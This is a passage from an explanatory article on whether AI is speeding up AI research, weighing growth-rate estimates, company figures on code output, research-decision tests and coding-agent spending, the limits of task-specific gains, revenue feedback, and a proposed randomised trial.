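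An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase in the growth rate. If the fourfold gain consisted of one doubling over the first 12 points and another over the last four, productivity would now be rising by about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the nine economists who wrote the paper call its calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

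Other measurements from the AI companies also show increasing use of AI in research:

- Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* for an eightfold rise from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 in the lines of code each engineer added to the company's software per day.
- In the same company's tests of research decisions, a 2026 model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.
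- Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

These figures measure code, choices and spending rather than the rate of discovery. In the GitHub study described earlier, a large increase in coding activity came with a much smaller increase in software releases. The test of research decisions comes closer to measuring research ability, but it doesn't show how much faster a project goes when the decisions are better.

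An acceleration might also be limited to certain tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at work that a computer can check with little computation, such as making a program run faster. Some of this work has limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient on that chip. Progress could therefore speed up while AI systems make these improvements and slow down when none are left.

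The 15% threshold doesn't account for revenue, which could strengthen the feedback. Companies that sell better AI systems earn more and can buy more computers and data to build the next ones. This loop is slower because it depends on customers, investors and construction, but it allows hardware to grow, whereas the assumption of fixed hardware kept Naam's limit low.

The least certain number is how much each gain in capability adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring it with a randomised trial, which could compare the output of researchers given more and less capable models.
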